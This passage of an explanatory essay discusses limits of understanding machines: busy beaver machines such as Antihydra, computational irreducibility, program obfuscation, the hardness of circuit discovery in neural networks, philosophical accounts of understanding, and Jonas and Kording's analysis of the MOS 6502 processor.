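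But each number in Antihydra's sequence is determined by the one before it, not by chance, and nobody has proved that the odd numbers will never far outnumber the even ones. The Collatz conjecture concerns a similar rule. If you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, the conjecture is that you will always reach 1. Conway proved in 1972 that no method can answer every question in a broader class of Collatz-like problems, but his proof doesn't show that the question about Antihydra is unanswerable.

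AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026, but apparently not Antihydra or the sixth busy beaver value, both of which BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed as unsolved on 21 November. AI did help with the other six-state machines, and the list of undecided ones shrank from 1,214 in February to 608 at the end of October. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Google's Gemini models that looks for patterns on a machine's tape, guesses a short arithmetical rule for them, and proves the rule in Lean, another proof checker. It found exact rules for eleven machines that nobody had analysed, but nobody yet knows whether any of the eleven stops.

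Antihydra also shows that someone who only watches a machine can miss some of its rules. In an example from Dos Santos and colleagues, the system's first guess at Antihydra's rules left out the case in which the machine stops, because that case never came up in the recorded run. The system found it by starting the machine from tapes it chose itself.

People who study Antihydra can look up any rule and trace any step. They have exact higher-level rules that they can prove, and they can predict where the machine will be after a billion rounds, but they still cannot say whether it will ever stop. This could change. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the sixth Busy Beaver value, but they say they are keeping up a tradition, and Brady's earlier prediction was proved wrong after 34 years.

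A result from another area of mathematics can settle whether a machine ever stops. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Joseph Shunia published a 120-state machine in September that stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is false. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports that in November Levent Alpoge of Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis, which he had found with the company's Claude model and released in Lean. Any proof of the hypothesis also proves that Shunia's machine never stops. Other machines, including one with 748 states, search for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. If the axioms are consistent, these machines never stop, but by Gödel's theorem nobody can prove this from the axioms themselves.

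### Real computers have finite memory

Whether a real computer will halt is decidable in principle because its memory is finite, unlike a Turing machine's tape. If the computer receives nothing from outside while it runs, it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, since its memory has a limited number of possible states. Once it returns to exactly an earlier state, it will repeat what it did after that state forever. One can therefore find out whether it halts by running it until it stops or repeats a state.

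A computer's behaviour is hard to work out from its design because the computer has so many possible states. One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, each 0 or 1, which allows 2^8,192 states, or about 10^2,466, not counting the processor's. A computer that had carried out a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36. A laptop has millions of times more memory than a kilobyte.

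No method can always tell, in far fewer than *T* steps, whether a program stops within *T* steps. Suppose one could. A version of CONTRARY with a time limit could apply the method to itself, get the answer with most of its *T* steps left, and do the opposite. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published a rigorous theorem of this type in 1965. So for real machines, the halting theorem becomes a limit on how quickly the answer can be found. A method for finding it exists, but in the worst cases it takes about as long as running the program.

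### Behaviour that people learn by running the system

The theorem about the amount of computation needed does not show whether any particular program has a shortcut. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram thinks a great many systems have none. In the 1980s he introduced the term computational irreducibility to describe systems whose behaviour nobody can work out much faster than by running them or doing as much calculation.

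Wolfram's favourite example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells that are all updated at once. A cell becomes black if its left neighbour was black while the cell itself and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. If the row starts with a single black cell, the later colours of that cell look random. To find its colour after a million steps, people run the rule a million times. Irreducibility was still a conjecture for Rule 30 in 2019, when Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether finding the colour after *n* steps takes computational effort at least proportional to *n*.

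Disorderly behaviour is weak evidence that a system can be predicted only by running every step. Rule 90 is a row of black and white cells that update together in steps. At each step, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from a random row, it produces what looks like noise. But after 1,024 steps, a cell is black exactly when only one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start. Anyone who knows this can work out that row without computing the steps in between.

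A very long run isn't good evidence that a machine will never stop. The longest-running six-state machine known to stop takes so many steps that the number is physically impossible to write out in standard notation, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025). Nobody ran it to the end, but a contributor known as mxdys worked out that it stops. Antihydra has shortcuts too, since each round of the arithmetic replaces many steps of the machine. People have followed 275 billion rounds, which correspond to a number of machine steps with about 97 billion digits.

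The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea to define emergence, the appearance of large-scale behaviour that seems to go beyond a system's parts. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he called a large-scale state weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the small parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulation. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells, provides simple examples. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. People discovered by running the game that one pattern of five live cells, the R-pentomino, changes unpredictably for 1,103 generations before it settles down.

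Emergence as Bedau defines it is not mysterious, since everything still follows from the rules. A pattern meets his definition only if there is no shortcut for predicting it, and this is usually unproved. But it has been proved that no method can tell, for every pattern in the Game of Life, whether it will die out. This follows from the halting theorem, because people have shown how to build a general-purpose computer out of the game's patterns.

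If a maker has to run her system to learn what it will do, she gets a correct prediction but little explanation of it. Someone who has watched the R-pentomino in Conway's Game of Life knows that it takes 1,103 generations to stabilise, but probably couldn't say why it doesn't take 900.

### Code that hides how it works

Programmers can also make a program hard to understand on purpose, for example to hide a password or a trade secret inside it. This is called obfuscation, and it means rewriting the program without changing what it does. Whoever receives the rewritten program has its complete design and can run it on any input.

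Ideally, scrambling a program's code would prevent a reader from learning anything she couldn't learn by trying inputs on a sealed copy. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that nobody can achieve this for all programs. Their proof uses two programs that share a pair of long secret numbers, *a* and *b*. The lock program outputs *b* if its input is *a*, and otherwise outputs 0. The tester takes the code of another program, runs it on *a*, and reports whether the result is *b*. If both programs were sealed, she would almost never guess *a*, so she couldn't tell the lock from a program that always outputs 0. But if she has any working code for the lock, however scrambled, she can give it to the tester and find out which of the two it is.

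Cryptographers therefore turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs are equally long and give the same output for every input, nobody can tell in a reasonable time which of them an obfuscated version came from. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to do this in 2020, assuming that four kinds of mathematical problem are extremely hard to solve. Nobody had proved any of these assumptions, and one would fail if somebody built a large quantum computer.

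If the assumptions hold, obfuscation is a counterexample to premise 4, the claim that whoever has a complete blueprint understands the machine completely. Someone who receives an obfuscated program can look up every instruction, trace every step and predict the output for any input by running it. But if a readable version and a baffling one of the same length do the same job, the recipient cannot tell which one her copy was made from. The original programmer may understand the program perfectly well, since she has the version she wrote.

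### Finding circuits in a neural network

A simple neural network that turns one photograph into one label always halts, because it does a fixed number of multiplications and additions. Its makers can therefore find out with little computation what it will do with any one photograph. Finding which parts of the network are responsible for the answer takes more work. Researchers call a part of a network that carries out a particular task a circuit.

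Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how hard this search is in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024). One task is to find the smallest circuit that gives the same answer as the whole network on a single input. A network with only 100 units has 2^100 possible sets of units, about 10^30, which is far too many to try one by one. The researchers proved that this task and many like it are NP-hard, so a fast method for any of them would also give a fast method for thousands of notoriously difficult problems, such as timetabling a large school. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. Many of the tasks stay hard even if the network is restricted in various ways or an approximate answer is enough.

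These worst-case results show that no fast method is likely to work on every network, but the networks people actually train could be easier than the worst ones. Adolfi and colleagues also found some more modest questions that researchers can answer efficiently, so a researcher who does not need the smallest circuit may still learn something useful.

### Programs that people can reason about

A programmer could reply that she only has to understand the programs she writes, not all programs, and she can choose to write ones she can reason about. For example, Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others can be shown to work for infinitely many inputs without running it. The method divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. Starting with 48 and 18, this gives 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then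 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. The second number gets smaller every time and can't go below zero, so the method always stops. Any number that divides both members of one pair also divides both members of the next, and vice versa, so the answer is always right.

The Collatz rule takes no more lines of code than Euclid's method, but Dos Santos and colleagues still described the conjecture as an open problem in October 2026. A programmer who needs her program to finish can avoid loops of that kind, and sometimes she has to. Linux, a widely used operating system, lets people add small programs to its core only if an automatic checker can establish that they will finish. Such a checker doesn't contradict the halting theorem, because it may reject programs that would have finished. The deciders in the busy beaver proof did much the same by answering "unknown". Engineers can go further and prove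 that a whole program meets its specification.

This is a good reply for programs that somebody wrote with such an argument in mind, but it doesn't help with programs that people found. Blanchard and colleagues call their Turing machines "algorithms in the wild" because nobody engineered them, and compare them to deep-sea life. The weights of a neural network are a mixed case. People design the training, but it normally gives no advantage to weights that a person can follow unless they also make fewer errors.

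## What does understanding add to knowledge?

A pupil can use Euclid's method and get the right answer every time without having heard the argument that it works. If her teacher has told her that the answers are always right, she knows that too, but most people would say that she doesn't yet understand the method. Plato and Aristotle called what she lacks *episteme*. Translators usually write "knowledge", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), several scholars have argued since about 1980 that "understanding" is closer. A person can know that it is raining just by looking, even if she knows nothing else about rain. Someone with *episteme* has a systematic grasp of a subject, and for Aristotle she must also grasp the cause or explanation of what she knows. Plato also uses the word for what the flute player has and the flute maker lacks.

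The Greeks set a very high standard for understanding. Aristotle seems to have expected people to deduce the facts from first principles. Today we say that someone understands why a cup of coffee spilled if she saw a knee hit the table. Philosophers still disagree about what her understanding adds to the knowledge that it spilled. A short computer program is a good test of their answers because nothing about its construction is hidden.

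### A program that anyone can carry out

Minsky (1967) printed a square-root program in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* and attributed the method to Isaac Newton. X is the number whose root is wanted, and R is the current estimate, which starts at 1. The program runs the lines below and repeats them as long as V, ignoring any minus sign, is more than .001. If X is 2, it needs three rounds.

| Line | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
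|---|---|---|---|
| S = X/R | 2 | 1.3333 | 1.4118 |
| T = R + S | 3 | 2.8333 | 2.8284 |
| R = T/2 | 1.5 | 1.4167 | 1.414216 |
| U = R × R | 2.25 | 2.0069 | 2.000006 |
| V = X − U | −0.25 | −0.0069 | −0.000006 |
| Go round again? | yes | yes | no |

Anyone who can add, multiply and divide can fill in this table. As Minsky pointed out, the current state and the next step are clear at each line, but it takes mathematics to show that R will end up close enough to the root. Until somebody does the mathematics, he wrote, one should think of the program as expressing "a useful but poorly understood idea".

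The last line of a slightly revised text of Minsky's essay has V instead of R, apparently by mistake. A clerk who followed it exactly would give −0.000006 as the result for 2, and if she knew only the instructions, she would have no reason to object.

### Why it works

R and X/R always multiply to give X. If R is bigger than the root, X/R must therefore be smaller than it, and the other way round. The root lies between them, so their average is a sensible next guess. To see how good a guess it is, call the root *r*, so that X = *r*², and subtract *r* from the new estimate:

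(R + *r*²/R)/2 − *r* = (R² − 2*r*R + *r*²)/2R = (R − *r*)²/2R

Each new error is the square of the previous error divided by twice the previous estimate. For the square root of 2, the starting value of 1 is too low by about 0.41, and the next three estimates are too high by about 0.086, 0.0025 and 0.000002.

With this formula, a programmer can answer many questions without running the program. A square is never negative, so after the first round the estimate is never too low and V is never positive. If she forgot to ignore the minus sign in the test, the program would always stop after one round and would give 1.5 for the root of 2. She can choose any positive starting value, because the formula holds for all of them. If she divided T by 3 instead of 2, the estimate for the root of 2 would stay at 1 and the program would never stop.

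The formula can also lead her to a real fault. It describes the error in R, but the program tests V. For small inputs, V can be tiny even when R is badly wrong. The root of 0.0001 is 0.01, but the program stops at about 0.032, because the square of 0.032 is already within 0.001 of 0.0001. Someone who had tried the program only on 2, 9 and 100 would not have noticed the fault.

She can also adapt the method to cube roots by replacing X/R with X/R² and changing the test to match. If R is slightly too high, X/R² is too low by about twice as much, so a plain average overshoots and the error only halves each time. Counting R twice, as (2R + X/R²)/3, cancels the two errors. Starting from 1, this gives 1.3333, 1.2639 and then 1.2599 for the cube root of 2, which is correct to four decimal places.

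### Knowing the cause

On the account closest to Aristotle's, understanding why something happened is knowing its cause. Grimm defends this view in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* and quotes Peter Lipton, who held that understanding requires only more knowledge of the ordinary kind, not a special "superknowledge".

Duncan Pritchard objects that someone can know the cause of an event without understanding why it happened. In his example, a small boy asks the fire chief why his house burned down, and the chief tells him that the wiring was faulty. Because the boy believes the chief, who is a reliable source, he now knows the cause. But Pritchard denies that the boy understands why the house burned down, because he has no conception of how faulty wiring could start a fire. A new programmer is in the same position if a colleague tells her that the square-root program works because it averages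 R with X/R. She can repeat this true explanation without understanding how the averaging produces a square root.

Grimm replies that there are two ways of knowing a cause. The boy might just accept the chief's sentence, or he might see how the fire depended on the wiring and realise that the house would still be standing if the wires had been sound. Grimm thinks the second way is enough for some understanding, although the fire chief has much more. Similarly, he says, most people understand why their eyes water when they chop onions, because they know the onion is the cause. A chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible understands it better, and can say which other vegetables would have the same effect. Grimm argues that if only the deepest explanation counted, we would lack most of the understanding we think we have.

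By Grimm's standard, the new programmer understands a little if she sees that, without the averaging, the estimate for 2 would jump between 1 and 2 forever. Pritchard would presumably ask for more. But they agree that someone can accept a true sentence with "because" in it and still not understand. Much of their dispute is therefore about where understanding starts.

The square-root program raises a different difficulty for the word "cause". The clerk who filled in the table knows what caused 1.414216 to appear, because she halved 2.828431. She still doesn't know why this number is close to the square root of 2, and nothing *causes* it to be close. Grimm allows for such cases by counting other kinds of dependence as well. In an example he takes from David-Hillel Ruben, St Francis was a good man because he was benevolent, but his benevolence did not cause his goodness in the way a push causes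 a fall. The algebra above also explains something without giving a cause in this narrow sense. A blueprint lets a patient person find the narrow cause of everything a machine does, so Premise 4, that whoever has the blueprint understands the machine completely, looks far more plausible if "why" questions are only about causes of that kind.

### What someone who understands can do

Alison Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. A person who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it and give one in her own words. She can also work out the conclusion from the reason, find the reason when given the conclusion, and do both for similar cases. In one of Hills's examples, somebody believes on good authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms. If she has no idea what to say about fish, or about animals kept in better conditions, she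 doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong.

Hills's list of abilities is a good test of whether a student understands the square-root program. Memorising the derivation would let her recite it but would not help her with cube roots. Some philosophers doubt that these abilities set understanding apart from knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Emily Sullivan's argument that ordinary knowledge takes ability too, since a driver knows that the light is red only if she would have noticed had it been green. But the driver only has to keep track of one fact, while the student has to work out facts that nobody has given her.

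If understanding is an ability, a maker can't pass it on just by handing over the documents. Hills and others compare it to a skill, which nobody acquires merely by being told. Grimm points out that people do sometimes pass on understanding in a word, as when someone who arrives late says "traffic." This works because the listener already knows about roads and cars. A mathematician could explain the square-root program to another mathematician almost as quickly, but she would have to teach a child algebra first.

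Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of how pieces of information about a subject fit together. This fits the clerk's problem, since she knows every line separately but has not noticed that R and X/R lie on opposite sides of the root. Kvanvig also requires truth, which a story can lack even when its parts fit together. Suppose someone thinks that the program halves the error in every round. This would explain why it eventually reaches the root, and they might feel quite satisfied. But if the error halved each round, it would take six more rounds to fall from 0.086 to below 0.002, and the program takes two. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, Wayne Riggs calls a state like this "intelligibility", a sense of order that isn't tied to truth.

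Kvanvig does not think that understanding requires people to reach the truth reliably. In his example, someone in a room full of falsified history books happens to pick up the one accurate book and learns why the Comanches dominated the southern plains. Kvanvig thinks she understands this but does not know it, because she could so easily have picked up a different book. Pritchard accepts understanding by luck if the source is reliable, but not if a story somebody made up to deceive her happens to be true. Grimm answers that knowledge of causes, in his sense, may also be compatible with luck. The dispute makes little difference for the mathematics of a program, because a programmer who found the derivation in the one good manual on a shelf of bad ones could check the algebra herself instead of relying on the manual.

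### Explanations that are not quite true

Catherine Elgin goes further than Kvanvig and argues that people can understand something through false claims. Copernicus said the Earth goes round the Sun in a circle. Kepler corrected the circle to an ellipse, and later astronomers gave up the idea of absolute motion, which both had relied on. Elgin thinks people understood the planets better at each stage, even though a central claim was false in the earlier stages. A child who believes humans descended from apes also has some grasp of evolution, even though strictly speaking humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape.

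The explanation of the square-root program also wrongly treats R as a number with unlimited digits. Most computers store only about sixteen digits and round off the rest. For ordinary inputs this makes no practical difference. The formula implies that the program will always stop, because once R is above the root, the error at least halves in every round. But if X is 8,796,093,022,208 (2 to the power 43), the program never stops on a computer that uses the standard sixteen-digit format, because no number the computer can store has a square within .001 of X.

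Pritchard replies to Elgin that people who use simplifications of this kind need not believe them. A scientist can use the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that does not exist, without believing that the gas exists. The example of the large input supports him, because a programmer who knows that exact arithmetic is a simplification has a reason to look for such inputs, whereas one who believes it literally will be certain that the program always stops. Pritchard's reply works less well for the child in Elgin's example, who does believe that humans descended from apes and still seems to understand more than a child who thinks humans have always existed.

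### Can anyone understand a machine fully?

Knowing a single fact is usually all or nothing, but understanding comes in degrees. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, uses the personal computer as an example. Some people know about its hardware, others know about one piece of software, and most just use it. He thinks all of them understand something about their computers, and that the useful question is what they understand. He measures depth of understanding mainly by the range of questions a person can answer about what would happen if things were different.

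This measure has no obvious upper limit. Christoph Kelp has suggested that a person would understand something to the maximum if she knew everything about it and had connected it all as well as possible. We count people as understanding something if they come near enough to this for the task at hand. But no one can reach the maximum even for the square-root program if the questions may cover any change to its lines, because enough changes can turn it into any other program, and no method can tell for every program whether it stops. The derivation does completely answer the narrower question of why the method finds the roots of positive numbers, given exact arithmetic, unless someone asks why the rules of algebra hold. So "fully understood" makes sense if the speaker says which questions she means.

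Heck (2026) writes in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that completely understanding a phenomenon would take a being like Laplace's demon, who knows every variable and condition in the system. The clerk is practically in that position with the square-root program. Given unlimited time, she can also answer any question about an altered line by carrying out the altered program, as long as it stops. This would put her near the top by Ylikoski's measure, but she still couldn't say why the answers are square roots.

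Henk de Regt's account handles the clerk's case better. He holds that a person understands a theory if she can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. If X is a million, someone who understands the program can see that the first average will be about 500,000, that R will then roughly halve each round until it nears 1,000, and that it will settle within a few more rounds. The clerk has to go through all 14 rounds to learn this.

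Daniel Wilkenfeld has proposed that understanding something means having compressed information about it into a small core from which one can produce the rest when needed. This also explains why a person who knows the derivation is better off than someone with a long printed table of square roots. But the program is a very compact version of that table, and the clerk can produce any entry from it. The account is therefore plausible only if the information to be compressed includes more than the outputs, such as how large the errors are and what the program would do if its lines were altered. A person can work these out from the formula for the error, which is short.

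If explanations compress, they leave things out, so a complete description might get in the way of understanding. A full log of the program's run on a million has 86 entries, all true, but a reader could study it for a long time without learning why the method works. Linda Zagzebski argues that the whole truth can be too much for a limited mind. Physics pupils learn that a falling object in a vacuum speeds up by 32 feet per second every second. This ignores the pull of everything except the Earth, but she thinks for most purposes people understand more by believing it than by trying to take in the far more complicated truth.

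Leaving something out can also be informative. Michael Strevens argues that idealised explanations help people by separating what makes a difference from what doesn't. In the program's text, the line that sets R to 1 looks as important as the line that averages. The number 1 doesn't appear in the derivation, and from this a reader can learn that another positive starting value would lead to the same root. She can learn this without discarding the blueprint, and with unlimited attention she could keep every detail in mind as well. So a complete description can hinder understanding in practice, but hardly in principle. A busy reader can also miss which level of description she should look at.

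### Overrating one's own understanding

*Depth and deference* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, 2015) reports four experiments showing that ordinary speakers require a deeper explanation to say that someone "understands" something than to say that she "knows" it, though they are less strict when judging themselves.

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a series of experiments on how well people think they understand everyday devices. Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7. Wilson writes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* that they saw what a person at levels 1, 4 and 7 could say about a crossbow. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the main procedure, in which participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of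 them work. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

The ratings fell sharply once people had tried to explain, and Ylikoski reports that many participants were shocked by their own ignorance. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much smaller or absent when they asked about facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests that people are not simply overconfident about everything. Other researchers have also found the illusion for devices. They include Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), whose *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees* reports three studies with 607 participants. In *Knowing the limits of one’s understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) found the illusion in second and fourth graders.

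Part of the illusion may come from the wording of the question. When someone asks how well you understand a zipper, you may think of what it is for and how to use it, and only later find out that the experimenter meant the teeth and the slider. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, tested this on 83 students, who rated 15 objects and explained a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Among students asked from the start about the objects' physical workings, the illusion shrank for the zipper and disappeared for the air pump. This weakens the claim that people badly misjudge their knowledge of mechanisms. It also means that people who say they understand a device may be thinking of its use, and the same confusion could just as easily arise in an argument about computers.

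Explaining how one thing works can make people more modest about their understanding of other things. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that after explaining how a zipper works, people also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Wilson found that the correction to people's ratings partly lasted for a week.

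Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes of the illusion, two of which apply to people who have a blueprint. One is that people mistake what they could read off an object in front of them for something they know. A programmer with the square-root program on her screen can answer any question about a single step at a glance, so she may never notice that she can't say why the steps lead to a root. The other is that people rarely have to explain how things work, so they seldom find out that they can't. Makers who work in groups may also mistake their colleagues' understanding for their own. Wilson describes experiments in which people rated their understanding of an invented phenomenon more highly if they heard that scientists understood it and that the explanation was easy to obtain.

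None of these experiments asked designers about their own designs, which they have usually had to explain to somebody. But Ylikoski argues that scientists are prone to the same illusion. His reasons are that they rely on colleagues whose work they are not competent to judge, and that journals give detailed rules for reporting data and methods but none for explanations. He had no measurements of the illusion among experts.

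## Can someone hold a machine's complete wiring diagram and still not understand it?

The square-root program has only a few lines, so a reader who knows some algebra can work out why it finds roots. A processor has thousands of transistors, and a complete list of them and their connections doesn't include adders, instructions or any other concept an engineer would use to explain it. The designers planned these things, so they didn't have to recover them from the list. Someone with the list but not the plan is therefore a better test of premise 4, the claim that whoever has the complete blueprint understands the machine completely.

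### Biologists and a broken radio

Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined a test of this kind. He studied how cells die, a field that was producing about 10,000 papers a year, yet its researchers seemed to him to understand the subject less as the facts accumulated. To find out why, he asked how biologists would repair an old transistor radio if all they knew was that it should play music.

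They would buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the hundred or so parts into families by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time. Somebody would find that the music stops without a certain long metal object, and would name it the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere would show that some radios play well without it but need a graphite object, the Really Important Component. After a long quarrel, a third researcher would discover a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. Lazebnik doesn't say so, but the two objects are presumably aerials for different wavebands.

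The biologists could repair a radio with a burnt-out part, because the part would look different. They would probably fail if several adjustable parts were out of tune, since those parts would look the same and have the same connections as before. Lazebnik thought a trained repairman would succeed because of the language engineers use. A circuit diagram has standard symbols and gives the value of each part, and an engineer can spot a familiar group of parts, such as an amplifier, in a device she has never seen.

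### Neuroscience on a games console

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording ran a more thorough version of this test. Nobody knows how a brain works, so it is hard to check whether a method of studying brains gives the right answer. But engineering students learn how a processor works, so Jonas and Kording tried the methods on one.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's games console. Another team had dissolved the casings of several of these chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors connect. That team's simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and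 Pitfall for ten seconds each, with nobody playing, and treated the three games as the chip's behaviours.

They knew what a good answer would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and goes on to the next. Small stores called registers hold the numbers it is working on, and an arithmetic unit adds them using a row of one-bit adders, each built from gates.

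The analysis began with the wiring. A program that groups parts by their pattern of connections had sorted the transistors around the registers into several kinds. One kind keeps a stored value from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, and two others mostly turn "on" signals into "off" signals. The groups correspond to different jobs, but nothing about them suggests that the processor follows instructions.

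Neuroscientists also study what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still got as far as its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. For another 200 it stopped two games, and for 186 it stopped only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Some of those 186 affected only Donkey Kong, probably because that game used some simple operation while starting up that the other two did not. Nobody can have designed a transistor for Donkey Kong, because the chip went on sale in 1975 and the game came out in 1981.

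Another standard method is to look for what a cell is tuned to. Some cells in the visual part of the brain, for example, fire most when the animal sees an edge at a particular angle. Jonas and Kording compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, and found a few that were strongly tuned to brightness. They knew from the design that none of the five transistors they gave as examples is directly related to brightness. Both the brightness and the transistors' work probably varied with the stage of the game.

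They then looked at 64 transistors together. Most pairs showed little tendency to switch on at the same time, which suggests that they act independently, but predictions that assumed independence failed badly for the whole group. Researchers have found the same combination in nerve cells and have often taken it as a clue to how the cells interact. Transistors interact in quite different and much simpler ways but produce the same combination, so it can't be a very informative clue. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip gave rhythms that looked rather like brain waves but were by-products of the computation.

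To find out which regions influence each other, Jonas and Kording tested whether past activity in one region helped predict later activity in another. The method correctly detected some influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, the register where results collect. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it falsely detected communication between two independent parts of the decoder.

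The last method came closest. It compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six patterns that account for most of that activity. One pattern followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it, both real features of the design. However, Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and someone new to the chip would not have had that list. Even with the list, knowing that a chip has a clock does little to explain how it adds.

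Many of these findings are true, but they don't explain how the chip works. They link transistors directly to games or to overall activity, while the real explanation involves adders, registers and instructions, which none of the methods was designed to look for. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more if they had made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, or if they had known that processors contain adders and had searched for one.

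### Objections to the experiment

Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, objects that they left out a method neuroscientists use, stimulating small groups of cells and recording the effect. Someone who varied the voltages on a single transistor would soon learn how it works. She could then test a handful of transistors and discover the gates, move on to a small circuit such as an adder, and finally use the wiring diagram to put the modules together.

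This would probably work on the 6502, but she would need some ideas of her own. An adder for two eight-bit numbers and a carry has 131,072 possible inputs. She could try them all and print the results, but she would recognize the table as addition only if she thought of reading the voltages as binary digits. She would also have to know where the adder begins and ends. Benster sees this difficulty with the brain, since nobody knows what its modules are or whether it has a hierarchy like a chip's.

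In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues think more data or better statistics would not have helped. They object that ten seconds of a game without a player is hardly behaviour, and that Jonas and Kording had no hypothesis about what the chip was for. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study the game, including how the figures on the screen respond to the joystick and how the score changes, and then ask how the chip makes this possible.

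They are right that it helps to begin with the task, but the game may be the wrong task. Studying Donkey Kong would mostly reveal how that program works, and the same chip also runs Space Invaders. The processor's task is to carry out whatever instructions it receives, so the behaviour to study would be instructions going in and results coming out.

Other critics could object that a chip is not a brain. Jonas and Kording agree that neurons are noisy and far more varied than transistors, and that a brain can often make up for damage, while losing one transistor may stop a chip altogether. These differences are a serious concern when asking whether brain research is on the right track, but they matter much less here, because premise 4 is about computers. They should also have made the chip easier to understand, since it has one type of transistor, no randomness, and no part that the researchers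 could not reach. Krakauer and colleagues point out a similar problem with a real nervous system, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists know every cell and connection in it, but they still can't fully explain how it produces the worm's behaviour.

The experiment is evidence that people can have a complete description of a machine, run any test they like on it, and still fail to understand it using methods that experts consider good. It doesn't show that the machine can never be understood from its wiring. Jonas and Kording say that neuroscientists could understand a processor, but not with their current approaches.

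### What the designers had

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that understanding a system that processes information means answering questions at three levels. One of his examples was a cash register. The top level is what the register computes and why. It adds, partly because the bill should not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the goods. The middle level is the algorithm, such as adding the digits from right to left and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, which could be cogwheels or transistors.

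Marr thought an algorithm was much easier to find by studying the problem it solves than by studying the hardware that runs it. Krakauer and colleagues quote his remark that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. The 6502's designers first decided which instructions the chip should carry out, then divided the work among modules, and drew the transistors last, whereas Jonas and Kording's methods started from the transistors.

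The designers also made decisions that do not appear in the wiring. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If a high voltage stands for 1, the gate computes "and", since it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. But if a high voltage stands for 0, the same gate gives 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it computes "or". A perfect description of the voltages fits both readings. An analyst may be able to tell which one the designers meant from how the rest of the machine uses the signal, but then she too is reasoning from the machine's purpose.

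The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting a machine, which he called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the machine's material and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the machine will do what its designers meant it to do. A programmer takes this stance when she writes an instruction to add two numbers and expects to get their sum, without thinking about voltages. Her prediction fails if the chip is faulty. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as if it had goals and information, and expects it to do whatever would be sensible. Dennett's example in a 1971 essay was a chess computer. Its opponent can't follow the program, but she can expect it to take a queen that she leaves undefended. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of the time were already too complicated for even their designers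 to predict from the design stance.

The chess player makes useful predictions without knowing the wiring, and Jonas and Kording's simulation predicts everything the 6502 does from the wiring alone. Neither kind of prediction provides the missing explanation of the chip, which belongs to the design stance.

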